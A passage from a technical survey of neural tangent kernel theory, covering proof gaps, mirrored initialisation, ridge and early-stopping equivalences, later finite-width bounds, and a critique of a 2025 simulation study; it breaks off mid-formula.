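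### Why κ = 1 is not enough

Kim and colleagues replace the 2019 theorem with a version with κ = 1. Their Theorem 3.3 states that for any ε and a sufficiently wide network, the trained prediction is within order ε of k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires the kernel matrix of the training inputs and the test input together to be positive definite.

The two-point example is a counterexample. It meets the theorem's conditions, because no two of its three inputs are parallel and the matrix is therefore positive definite. But as the width grows, the difference between the network's prediction and the kernel prediction approaches a normal variable with standard deviation 0.32. Only about 24% of random starts end within 0.1 of the kernel prediction, and increasing the width does not raise that share.

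Their proof goes wrong in choosing the starting point for the kernel model. In Lemma B.6, they start the kernel model from the network's own random outputs, at both the training inputs and the test input. The two models therefore agree at time zero, and the rest of the argument correctly shows that they stay close. But they take the kernel model's end point to be k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y, which is where it would end if it had started from zero. Among the weight vectors that fit the training data, gradient flow finds the one nearest to its starting point, and this is the shortest one only if it starts at zero. From the random starting point, the kernel model ends at k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y plus the remainder.

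Their theorem agrees with the formula of Lee and colleagues when the remainder is added to the kernel prediction, and their version of the perturbation bound also includes the squared logarithm and the factor for the length of k(x), which are missing from Lemma F.1.

### Mirrored initialisation

There is a simple way to keep κ = 1 and still start from exactly zero. Take two copies of the network, g(θ₁, x) and g(θ₂, x), give them the same random starting weights, and define the output as

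f(x) = [g(θ₁, x) − g(θ₂, x)]/√2.

The copies' outputs cancel before training, so f₀(x) = 0 for every input. During training, the minus sign makes a gradient step move the copies' weights in opposite directions, so their outputs stop cancelling.

The tangent kernel at the start is the same as for a single copy. Each copy contributes half its own kernel, since the factor 1/√2 enters twice, and the minus sign cancels when the gradient at x is multiplied by the gradient at x′. In a network with one hidden layer, the construction pairs each unit with a second one that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight.

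Using two copies doubles the size of the network, but it removes the random remainder, and the weights don't have to move the extra distance that a small κ requires. In the example at a width of 1,024 per copy, they move by about 1.4% of their starting length, compared with 39% for a single network with κ = 0.05. The κ = 1 version of the theorem also becomes plausible again, because a kernel model that starts from the network's outputs then starts from zero.

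Subtracting the starting function, so that the output is f(θ, x) − f(θ₀, x), has the same effect on the remainder and the kernel, but requires a frozen copy of the starting weights. Setting the outgoing weights to zero also makes the starting output zero, but it removes the incoming weights' part of the tangent kernel, so a wide network with one hidden layer would behave as if only its last layer were trained.

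### Training that matches ridge regression

None of these changes adds a ridge penalty. A network whose outputs start at zero and that trains to the end still fits every label exactly. One has to change the training objective to obtain kernel ridge regression with λ > 0.

Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data with Generalization Guarantee*, penalise the distance of the weights from their starting values. The objective becomes

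½ Σᵢ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

When the tangent kernel stays constant and the network's output starts at zero, f(θ, x) = φ(x)·β, where β = θ − θ₀. The objective is then half the ridge objective in the first section, so gradient flow converges to the predictor k(x)ᵀ(H* + λI)⁻¹y.

In the two-point example, the label vector is an eigenvector of H* with eigenvalue 1.682. A penalty of λ = 0.1 therefore multiplies the prediction by 1.682/1.782 and lowers it from 0.393 to 0.371.

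An output multiplier κ changes the effective strength of the penalty. The scaled network's kernel is κ²H*, so a penalty of λ on its weights has the same effect as a penalty of λ/κ² in ordinary kernel ridge regression. With κ = 0.05, a penalty of 0.1 acts like a penalty of 40, and the prediction falls to 0.016. A prediction of 0.371 would require a penalty of 0.00025, which acts like a penalty of 0.1.

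The penalty does not remove the random remainder either. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the remainder's standard deviation at the test input is 0.33, slightly more than without a penalty, because the network no longer fully corrects its starting errors on the training data. Hu, Li and Yu avoid the problem by taking the difference of two identical networks, as in mirrored initialisation.

Their second method reaches the same predictor without a penalty on the weights. Each training example gets its own extra variable bᵢ, which starts at zero, and training fits f(θ, xᵢ) + √λ bᵢ to yᵢ. The errors decay according to the matrix H* + λI, because each extra variable adds λ to its diagonal entry. After training, one discards the extra variables, and the network alone predicts k(x)ᵀ(H* + λI)⁻¹y. The extra variables fit part of each label, including some of its noise, so the network does not have to fit that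 part.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖θ‖², the squared length of the weight vector, so it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. The difference is large in a wide network. At a width of 10,000, the starting weight vector in the two-point example has a length of about 173. Shrinking all the weights by 1% moves the vector by 1.73, which is further than the 1.09 needed to fit the labels.

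The shrinkage also changes the kernel. With one hidden layer, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the tangent kernel by s². If gradient flow acts on a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² with λ = 0.1, the decay alone multiplies the starting weights by exp(−0.1t). By t = 5, the part of the kernel that comes from those weights has fallen to 37% of its original value, and greater width does not prevent this. Very weak decay over a short time barely affects the equivalence, but training to the end with a fixed amount of decay does not give kernel ridge regression with the original kernel.

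Early stopping resembles a ridge penalty more closely. For a wide network that starts from zero, stopping at time t fits a fraction 1 − exp(−μt) of the label component with eigenvalue μ, whereas ridge regression fits μ/(μ + λ). In the two-point example the labels have only one component, so a single stopping time can reproduce the ridge prediction. The condition

0.393 × (1 − exp(−1.682t)) = 0.371

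gives t ≈ 1.71 when solved with unrounded values. With κ = 0.05 the same point comes at t ≈ 685.

Other labels need other stopping times. If both training points had label 1, the relevant eigenvalue would be 2.318, and the ridge prediction would correspond to t ≈ 1.37. Labels that mix several components have no stopping time that matches ridge regression at every test input. The fitted fractions show how the two methods differ once they agree at an eigenvalue of 1.682:

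| Eigenvalue | Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | Early stopping, t = 1.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.318 | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 1.682 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.006 (two inputs 1° apart) | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Early stopping fits the large components more completely and the small ones less. The last row describes the difference between the labels of two nearly identical inputs, which is often mostly noise. Both methods fit little of it, while kernel regression without a penalty fits all of it. Under the common rule of thumb λ = 1/t, early stopping always fits more of each component than ridge regression does, but the two fractions differ by at most about 0.20.

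Early stopping also helps with proofs, because the weights have only a limited time to move and the slowest components need not converge. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the error of wide two-layer ReLU networks with biases on new data. The networks estimate the two regression functions needed by a method for bilevel optimisation, in which the objective of one learning problem depends on the solution of another.

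El Khoury and colleagues' bounds hold on average over the randomness, so a few very bad random starts could dominate the average. A statement that holds with probability 1 − δ avoids this problem. To deal with it, they replace the trained network with the zero function on a rare event and prove that training stays in the tangent-kernel regime outside that event.

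## Later proofs that extend the equivalence or show where it fails

The 2019 theorem compares a network with its kernel at one test input at a time, gives no usable bound on the required width, and covers only fully connected ReLU networks under gradient flow. Later proofs relax each of these limits, but usually tighten another. Two other conditions, squared loss and a width much greater than the depth, are essential to the equivalence.

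### All inputs at once

A guarantee for one test input at a time extends to most inputs, but it doesn't control the mean squared error. If a network differed from kernel regression by 100 on one input in 10,000, those inputs would add 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the mean squared gap. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, point out that earlier papers on the generalisation of wide networks overlooked this difference.

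*Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* closes the gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, biases and a mirrored start. Write f_nn(x, t) and f_ntk(x, t) for the predictions of the network and the kernel model at time t. For any ε > 0 and any closed, bounded set of inputs, a sufficiently wide network satisfies

|f_nn(x, t) − f_ntk(x, t)| ≤ ε for all x in the set and all t ≥ 0

with a probability that tends to 1 as the width grows. The statement covers the whole of training as well as its end, but it gives no rate.

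Li and colleagues extend it to deep ReLU networks. The hidden layers may have different widths, as long as the widest is at most a constant factor wider than the narrowest, which has m units. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at all times and at all inputs of length at most r is

O(r² m^(−1/12) √(ln m)).

The required width is polynomial in n, 1/λ0, ln(1/δ), the total length of the training inputs and the length of the label vector. The last two do not appear in the 2019 condition. The bound also allows r to grow with the width m, but no faster than a fixed power of m.

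The proof uses a union bound to compare the two kernels on a fine grid of inputs. It then shows that neither kernel can change much between neighbouring grid points, so agreement on the grid implies agreement everywhere. The resulting bound shrinks so slowly with width that halving it takes a network 4,096 times as wide, ignoring the logarithm.

Once the two predictors agree everywhere, theorems about the error of kernel regression also apply to the network, including unfavourable ones. For n equally spaced inputs on an interval with noisy labels, *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* proves that a wide network trained for long enough differs by at most order √(log n)/n² from the curve that joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. Such a curve fits the noise as well as the signal, so if the noise has variance σ², the mean squared error is about ⅔σ² no matter how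 many points there are. Stopping training at the right time instead gives an error of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for functions that the kernel can represent.

In El Khoury and colleagues' bilevel method, one of the networks has to fit a different set of labels for each value of the outer variable, so they prove an error bound that holds uniformly over these values. Earlier width conditions depend on the λ0 of the particular training set. El Khoury and colleagues show that, for random inputs, λ0 exceeds a known threshold with high probability, so the sample size and the failure probability determine the required width in advance.

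### Explicit rates for one hidden layer

In *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) compare the distribution of a trained network's output over random initializations with the infinite-width distribution that Lee and colleagues derived. They keep the network's random initial outputs, so they don't need a small multiplier to shrink them.

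They measure the gap by the squared Wasserstein distance W², the smallest mean squared difference that one can obtain by pairing draws from the two distributions. For a network with m hidden units and d inputs, at any test point and any time t,

W² ≤ r [ a₁ log m / (λ0³ m d) + a₂ d (1 + t⁸) / (λ0^r m^(r/4)) ].

The constants a₁ and a₂ do not depend on m, d or t. r can take any value from 5 upwards, but a larger r requires a larger minimum width.

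Because of the first term, the typical gap in predictions shrinks like √(log m / m), so a network about four times as wide has half the gap. Reducing λ0 tenfold increases the width needed for a given accuracy about a thousandfold.

The second term grows with time because the average includes rare random initializations in which the empirical kernel matrix has an eigenvalue near zero. Training time can still grow like any power of the width. If t = m, for instance, the second term vanishes for any r above 32. But the theorem does not cover unlimited training at a fixed width.

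The proof requires an activation function, such as the sigmoid, that is bounded and has a bounded, Lipschitz-continuous slope. This excludes ReLU, though Mosig García and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. They also suspect the rate can be improved, since the corresponding squared distance before training is only of order 1/m².

### Finite steps, smooth activations and random batches

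*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent for deep ReLU networks. After T steps of size η, the mean squared gap between the network and a kernel model that uses the network's own starting kernel is at most of order

L^(14/3) (ηT)^(7/3) m^(−1/3),

provided the width exceeds a polynomial in L, d and ηT. The starting kernel is itself within order m^(−1/6) √(dL) of its infinite-width limit.

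Smooth activation functions allow much faster rates. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, compare deep networks directly with gradient descent in the infinite-width kernel model. Up to logarithms, their bounds on the mean squared gap are

C^L d (ηT)⁴ / m for gradient descent and

C^L d (ηT)⁵ / m + η for stochastic gradient descent,

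where C depends on the activation function. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from one randomly chosen training example. This adds an error of order η, which smaller steps reduce but greater width does not.

Without ReLU's kink, the error in the starting kernel falls like m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−1/6).

The slow ReLU rate probably comes from the proofs rather than from ReLU itself. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the simple case where only the biases are trained. The tangent kernel is then an inner product of activation patterns, which record which units are active on each input. For each input, training switches at most order √m of the m units on or off, or about 1% of them at a width of 10,000, up to a constant. The kernel therefore changes by only order m^(−1/2), even though ReLU has a kink at zero.

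The theorem of Zhou and colleagues covers only networks that stop training early, so it does not replace the 2019 result. It requires ηT to be at most n/(C^L log(n/δ)). Because the loss is divided by n, this means t ≤ 1/(C^L log(n/δ)) in the time units used here. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, training stops by t = 0.1 even if C is 1. By then the network has fitted only about 10% of the label component along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

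Their kernel is also only one term of the full NTK. They freeze the output weights and pair the units in the last hidden layer, giving each pair equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights so that the network's output starts at zero. This pairing also cancels the gradients for all the lower layers at the start. In the wide limit, only the weights into the last hidden layer matter, so the kernel sum reduces to Σ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁾. Mirrored initialisation with two complete copies of the network avoids cancelling the lower-layer gradients.

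*Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) changes the optimiser to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. The network's training path again converges to an infinite-width limit, but the proof covers only a finite number of steps.

### Other architectures

In *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (2023), Lai, Yu and colleagues prove uniform convergence for residual ReLU networks, in which shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. It follows that, as for fully connected networks, early stopping achieves the best possible error rate for functions that the kernel can represent, and networks that overfit noisy data generalise poorly.

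Greg Yang's "tensor programs" cover far more architectures. A tensor program describes a network's forward and backward passes as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each unit. One limit theorem applies to every network of this form, including convolutional networks and transformers. Yang and Littwin (2021) extended the approach from random initialization to training, showing that under the NTK parameterisation these networks also follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit. But the result is asymptotic, and Mosig García and colleagues know of no explicit finite-width rates for trained networks at this level of generality.

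### How much width the proofs need in 2026

Later width conditions have much smaller exponents than Du and colleagues' n⁶/λ0⁴. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives a sufficient width of order 1/λ0² for gradient descent to reach a global minimum of the loss. Reaching a global minimum is a weaker conclusion than matching the kernel's predictions.

Zhou and colleagues give the width needed for generalisation in explicit powers of n. If the kernel can represent the target function exactly, and nothing further is assumed about how quickly its eigenvalues decay, gradient descent needs a width of order d n^(5/2) to reach an error of order n^(−1/2). Stochastic gradient descent needs d n³ for the same error. Both widths omit logarithms and the factor C^L. With 1,000 examples, they are about 3 × 10⁷ d and 10⁹ d. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric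 Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) also reaches an exponent of n below 3, for shallow networks with channel attention, a mechanism that reweights features.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a convergence proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, for a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function, frozen biases and a paired initialization. The paper also reduces the width needed for one step of the argument by a factor of 36 to 121 on synthetic data, but the complete theorem still requires impractical widths.

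| 2019 condition | Later result | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One test input at a time | All inputs in a ball, at all times (Li and colleagues) | Error bound falls only like m^(−1/12) |
| Unspecified polynomial width | Squared distance of order log m / m (Mosig García and colleagues) | One hidden layer, no ReLU, limited training time |
| Gradient flow | Gradient descent on deep ReLU networks (*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*) | Required width grows with training time |
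| ReLU and full gradients | Smooth activations and stochastic gradients (Zhou and colleagues) | Early stopping and a partial kernel |
| Fully connected layers | Residual networks (Lai and colleagues) | Inputs on a sphere |

In all these results, the width grows fast enough to keep other factors from changing the kernel much. Training time, depth and the scaling of the layers can each prevent width from having this effect. If the change in the kernel grows with the width, or keeps growing after the width is fixed, even an extremely wide network may not behave like kernel regression.

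### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss discussed earlier. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that no finite width keeps the kernel of such a network nearly constant forever. For fully connected and residual ReLU networks with biases, there is always a pair of inputs for which the empirical kernel K_t satisfies

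sup over t ≥ 0 of |K_t(x, x′) − Θ(x, x′)| ≥ λ0/(2n²).

The right-hand side does not contain the width.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that every kernel value on the training data stayed closer to its limit than this. The smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel matrix would then remain above λ0/2, and the loss would fall at a rate of at least

(λ0/2) × Σᵢ (predicted probability for example i − its label)².

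The loss would therefore tend to zero. Cross-entropy loss is positive at every finite output, so the outputs would have to grow without bound.

Unbounded outputs force the kernel to grow as well. For one hidden layer without biases and an input of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

K_t(x, x) ≥ 2√2 |f(x)| / √m.

At any fixed width, the right-hand side grows without limit as the output does, which contradicts the assumption that the kernel stayed close to Θ.

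The √m in this inequality also means the failure can take extremely long to appear. For a single training example with label 1 and a network with one hidden layer that starts at zero output, λ0 = 2 and n = 1, so the theorem guarantees a kernel change of at least 1. Solving the gradient flow in the wide limit shows that the kernel value rises from 2 to 3 when the output reaches about 0.87√m. The output grows only logarithmically with time, so this change takes until about t = 2,000 at a width of 100 and until roughly t = 10³⁷ at a width of 10,000.

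The kernel changes earlier in training when the labels are harder to fit. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on six equally spaced points around a circle with alternating labels. This is the same pattern that gave a zero eigenvalue in the bias-free example. The kernel changed visibly within 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

The guaranteed change is small for larger datasets. With 100 examples and λ0 = 0.1, it is 0.000005. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel grows without bound, as their experiments suggest, and how fast.

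For a fixed training time, a sufficiently wide classifier still stays close to its kernel model. The 2025 theorem shows only that no single width works for all training times.

### Depth in proportion to width

The 2019 theorem requires a width polynomial in the depth L, and its bound on the initial kernel requires a width of order L⁶. If depth and width grow at the same rate instead, the kernel stays random even before training.

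A short calculation shows why. Given the activities in one layer, the squared length of the next layer's activities is the old squared length times an average of m independent terms of the form 2 max(0, z)², with z standard normal. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has variance 5/m. After L layers, the mean of the squared length is still 1 for an input of length 1, but the mean of its square is

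(1 + 5/m)^L ≈ exp(5L/m).

The squared length of the last hidden layer is the output weights' term in the tangent kernel at x = x′. Its standard deviation is √(exp(5L/m) − 1):

| Depth L | Width m | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 |

The randomness depends only on the ratio of depth to width, L/m, so multiplying both by a million leaves it unchanged. When depth equals width, the distribution is so skewed that its median is about 0.08, while rare, very large values bring its mean up to 1.

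In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) proved the corresponding result for the full kernel of ReLU networks. They also showed that when depth and width grow together, the kernel changes non-negligibly in the first training step. Both this change and the kernel's randomness at initialization grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width.

A fixed kernel is still possible at great depth in some architectures. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, connect hidden layers at regular intervals directly to the output and keep the weight matrices small, so that layers far apart are nearly independent. The output is then a sum over layers, in which random errors largely average out instead of compounding as they would in a product. Tian and colleagues prove that a rescaled tangent kernel for this network has a limit as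 the depth goes to infinity and, under certain conditions, stays constant during training.

### Other scalings of the same wide network

The equivalence also fails at every width if the factor in front of each hidden layer is 1/m instead of √(2/m).

Suppose the single-example network starts near zero output and fits a label of 1 under squared loss. With the factor √(2/m) and a width of 10,000, training changes the kernel value at the training input by about 0.2%, and by less in wider networks. With the factor 1/m, the kernel value grows to 2.2 times its starting value, even in the infinite-width limit. The network still has a well-defined limit, but a kernel calculated before training does not describe how it learns.

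Yang and Hu (2021), in *Tensor Programs IV*, classified the infinite-width limits of fully connected networks when the multiplier, the initial size of the weights and the learning rate each vary as a power of the width. Many choices make training unstable or leave the network unable to learn. The rest give either a kernel limit or feature learning, but never both. Mosig García and colleagues note that the standard and NTK parameterisations both belong to the kernel group. An infinitely wide network is therefore equivalent to kernel regression only if its scaling belongs to that group, the loss is suitable and the depth grows much more slowly than the width.

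El Khoury and colleagues used the 1/m factor in an experiment on synthetic data, outside the scope of their theorem. They varied the initial size of the first-layer weights in the two networks of their bilevel method. The inner and outer test losses were lowest when both networks started with small weights, which favours feature learning. Both losses rose when either network started with larger weights, which moved it closer to the kernel regime.

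## Simulations that compare trained networks with the kernel predictor

The theorem bounds the difference between a trained wide network's prediction and the kernel prediction at the same input, so a simulation can test it by computing both and subtracting. For a fair test, the kernel must match the network's depth, biases and layer scaling. The network's outputs must start near zero, or the test must allow for the random variation they add to the trained predictions. Training must continue until the network fits the labels. The test also needs several widths, because the theorem is about large widths and the difference should shrink as the width grows.

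It helps to split the gap in two. Let f_lin be the linearised network, which keeps the gradients of the starting weights throughout training. Then

f_nn(x) − f_ntk(x) = [f_nn(x) − f_lin(x)] + [f_lin(x) − f_ntk(x)].

The first bracket measures how far training departs from the lazy regime. The second contains the error in the network's initial kernel and the effect of its random initial outputs. Most experiments measure only one of these brackets.

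### Networks and their linearised versions

Lee and colleagues measured how closely a trained network follows its linearised version. Their main test used a ReLU network with biases and five hidden layers of 2,048 units, and 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. They trained the network by full-batch gradient descent on squared loss with a learning rate of 0.01, and solved the equations of the linearised network from the same starting weights. Outputs, individual weights and losses agreed closely throughout training. The agreement was better with the network's own kernel at initialisation than with the infinite-width kernel.

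Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and found that the tangent kernel changed by an amount roughly proportional to 1/width. In untrained networks, the distance between the starting kernel and its infinite-width limit shrank more slowly, in proportion to 1/√width. At a width of 2,048, 1/√width is about 45 times as large as 1/width, so unless the constants of proportionality differ greatly, the randomness of the starting kernel causes much more error than the kernel's movement during training.

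Lee and colleagues also varied the width, the depth (from 1 to 16 for fully connected networks) and the number of training examples (from 32 to 4,096). The final gap between the network and its linearised version shrank as the width grew and widened as the dataset grew. They plot these gaps but don't tabulate them, so the trends are clearer than the exact values. The effect of dataset size fits the theorem, because the width it requires also grows with the number of training examples.

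The agreement extended well beyond the theorem's setting. A residual network with 1,024 channels stayed close to its linearised version on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, even with momentum and batches of eight images. Networks in the conventional parameterisation behaved similarly. The agreement was less robust under cross-entropy loss. Some outputs kept growing late in training, which made the gap between the two models much larger if they had already separated before the growth began.

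In these tests, the network and its linearised model have the same scaling and biases by construction, and their random starting outputs cancel because both models share them. But the linearised model uses the network's own random kernel, so close agreement doesn't show that either model is near the infinite-width prediction.

### Ensembles and the infinite-width prediction

To test the whole gap between trained networks and the infinite-width theory, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random initializations. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 units, tanh activation and no biases, and was trained on 128 examples. The test inputs lay on a straight line between two training inputs from different classes. The theory predicts the mean and spread of the outputs throughout training, so the outputs didn't have to start near zero.

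The measured mean and spread followed the predictions well. With 100 networks, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the spread, and the estimate of the spread is uncertain by about 7%, so the test could have missed discrepancies smaller than these. It was still precise enough to distinguish two kernels, since the prediction for training only the last layer was similar at the end of training but "noticeably *different*".

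Mosig García and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind in 2025. They trained 100 sigmoid networks with one hidden layer of 700 units until t ≈ 29, and another 100 with 1,000 units until t = 140, all on two points from a noisy sine curve. They plotted the trained functions at 200 test points against the Gaussian process's predicted mean and 95% band, and found that the process approximated the networks well.

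Their second experiment measured how the gap depends on width. For each of several widths from 2 to 256, they trained 10,000 networks on a single example until t = 10. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the networks' outputs at a test point and 10,000 draws from the predicted distribution. The distance fell roughly as a power law in width. They estimate that sampling noise would make the measurement meaningless above a width of about 650.

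The networks in these experiments are far narrower than the proofs require. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* calculates the width at which its machine-checked theorem guarantees that the training error decays for tanh networks with one hidden layer. The theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units for 16 training inputs in 8 dimensions, and up to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions. Lee and colleagues' tanh networks followed the infinite-width prediction with only 8,192 units per layer and 128 examples.

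Neither ensemble test used ReLU, the theorem's activation function, in its main results, although Mosig García and colleagues say their ReLU experiments suggest the same convergence.

### Kernels computed from finite networks

Arora and colleagues tested part of the second bracket on images of airplanes and cars, the first two classes of CIFAR-10. They compared exact convolutional tangent kernels with approximations from the gradients of untrained networks with 128 channels. Both versions then went through kernel regression. The figures for the finite kernels are medians over ten random draws:

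| Layers | Plain, exact | Plain, 128 channels | Pooled, exact | Pooled, 128 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.15% | 87.25% | 71.05% | 51.10% |
| 4 | 92.80% | 87.78% | 94.50% | 52.85% |
| 6 | 93.10% | 88.73% | 95.25% | 53.98% |
| 11 | 93.05% | 87.80% | 95.40% | 56.55% |
| 21 | 91.95% | 85.35% | 95.70% | 90.65% |

The approximation lowers accuracy by four to seven percentage points for plain networks. For networks with global average pooling, its accuracy is barely above chance at most depths but recovers at 21 layers, and Arora and colleagues don't explain why.

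Arora et al. present these results as evidence that linearising a finite network can lower its accuracy by 5%, and that studying the tangent kernel requires computing it exactly. The second conclusion follows for networks of this size, since an average over 128 channels has a typical relative error of about 1/√128, or 9%. The first doesn't follow, because the experiment contains no trained networks. A trained 128-channel network might agree closely with its own linearised version, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues, even if both were far from the infinite-width kernel.

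### The 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues

The most critical test comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran 50 trials on simulated data in January 2025. Each trial had 1,000 inputs in 15 dimensions. They drew the coordinates uniformly between −5 and 7 and say they rescaled the inputs to unit length. They drew the labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was NTKB, their own tangent kernel with biases, for one hidden layer. They used two thirds of the points for training and the rest for testing.

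The networks had one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units. Liu and colleagues trained them by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002, for 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with one hidden layer and 6,000 with two. They compared the networks with kernel regression under several kernels, using the root-mean-square error on the test labels:

| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
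|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel without biases (NTKA) | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Tangent kernel of Jacot and colleagues (NTKJ) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Tangent kernel that generated the labels (NTKB) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian process kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

A Laplace kernel, which has no layers, had an error of 0.104. The standard errors of these means are about 0.002 for the networks and below 0.001 for every kernel, so chance does not explain the main differences. The one-layer NTKB kernel is the best possible predictor because it generated the labels.

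Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence theorem "does not hold well in practice" and that its assumptions may be too strong to satisfy. They blame lazy training in particular. They give four reasons:

- The networks' errors were two to three times those of the tangent kernels.
- A second hidden layer reduced the network's error by 7.35%, while the kernels' errors rose by 3.43% (NTKA), rose by 0.013% (NTKB) or fell by 0.098% (NTKJ).
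- The Gaussian process kernel did as well as NTKJ and NTKB, although it describes networks before training.
- The Laplace kernel, which they call unrelated to neural networks, came closer to the networks' error than any tangent kernel did.

### Whether the networks met the theorem's conditions

Liu and colleagues measured each predictor's error against the labels but did not compare the predictions with each other. By the triangle inequality, though, the root-mean-square difference between two sets of predictions is at least the difference between their errors and at most their sum. For the one-hidden-layer network and NTKA, it lies between 0.126 and 0.288, so the network clearly did not reproduce the kernel's predictions. The Gaussian process kernel and NTKJ had equal errors, so their predictions could have been almost identical or differed by as much as 0.126.

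This gap contradicts the theorem only if the networks met its conditions, and the published description doesn't show whether they did. NTKA, NTKJ and NTKB correspond to networks with different biases and scaling, yet Liu and colleagues expected one network to match all three, although the kernels' errors differ by 28%. They don't report the trained networks' scaling, starting outputs, batch size or final training loss. If the outputs started with variance 1, as in the theorem's network before the small multiplier is applied, a random spread of roughly 0.15 would remain at the test points after full training, which is more than NTKA's entire error.

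The batch size matters because it determines how long the networks trained in the theorem's units of time. Most software averages the squared error over each batch. With batches of b examples, 3,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002 then amount to

t = 3,000 × 0.002 × 2/b = 12/b.

When the loss averages the squared errors over each batch, t is 12 for single examples and 0.375 for batches of 32, and it would be 0.018 if every batch contained all of the roughly 667 training examples. Summing the squared errors instead gives t = 12 at any batch size.

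How much of the labels a network fits in that time depends on the eigenvalues of its kernel matrix. For NTKA with one hidden layer and 667 inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in 15 dimensions, the eigenvalues form four groups:

| Part of the function | Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | Unlearned at t = 12 | Unlearned at t = 0.375 | Unlearned at t = 0.018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 230 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
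| Linear | 15 | 44 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Quadratic | 119 | 2.8 | 0% | 35% | 95% |
| Finer detail | 532 | 0.18 | 12% | 93% | 100% |

Some training error remains even in the most favourable case. The finest components have little effect on test predictions, but a network that has not fitted a third of the quadratic part, or nearly half of the linear part, will predict noticeably worse than the kernel. The final training loss would show which case applies.

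This calculation assumes the theorem's scaling. A network in the conventional parameterisation would train much faster. With a single learning rate, however, its infinite-width limit is the last-layer kernel, so the tangent kernel would be the wrong comparison.

The reported errors also don't fit the stated data. With unit-length inputs, about 0.07 of the variance in the labels comes from patterns of frequency four or higher. In 15 dimensions there are 2,940 independent patterns at frequency four alone, far more than 667 examples can determine. Even a predictor that knows the covariance exactly should therefore have an error of at least about 0.25, but the reported minimum is 0.063. The code may have scaled the inputs or the kernel differently from the published description. Inputs with length below 1 would have slowed the training of a bias-free network even more, because the eigenvalues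 of its kernel shrink with the square of the input length.

### Depth, the last-layer kernel and the Laplace kernel

The other three arguments concern patterns among the errors, and existing theory accounts for much of them.

Depth was already known to add little to ReLU kernels. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) studies kernels on the unit sphere that depend only on the inner product ρ of two inputs. The eigenfunctions of such a kernel are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, each with a frequency k. How fast the eigenvalues fall as k increases determines which functions the kernel can represent.

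They proved that the rate depends on how smooth the kernel is at the ends of its range, ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. If the kernel there is a polynomial in the distance from the end plus a term proportional to that distance to the power ν, with ν not a whole number, its eigenvalues generally fall like

k^(−d−2ν+1).

For the ReLU tangent kernel, ν is ½, so the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d). Adding another ReLU layer doesn't change ν, because near ρ = 1 each layer maps ρ to almost exactly ρ. Deep and shallow kernels can therefore represent the same functions, apart from the odd frequencies missing from the bias-free kernel with one hidden layer.

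Depth still changes the constants. Near ρ = 1, the kernel for L hidden layers is approximately

(L + 1) × [1 − (L/(√2 π)) √(1 − ρ)],

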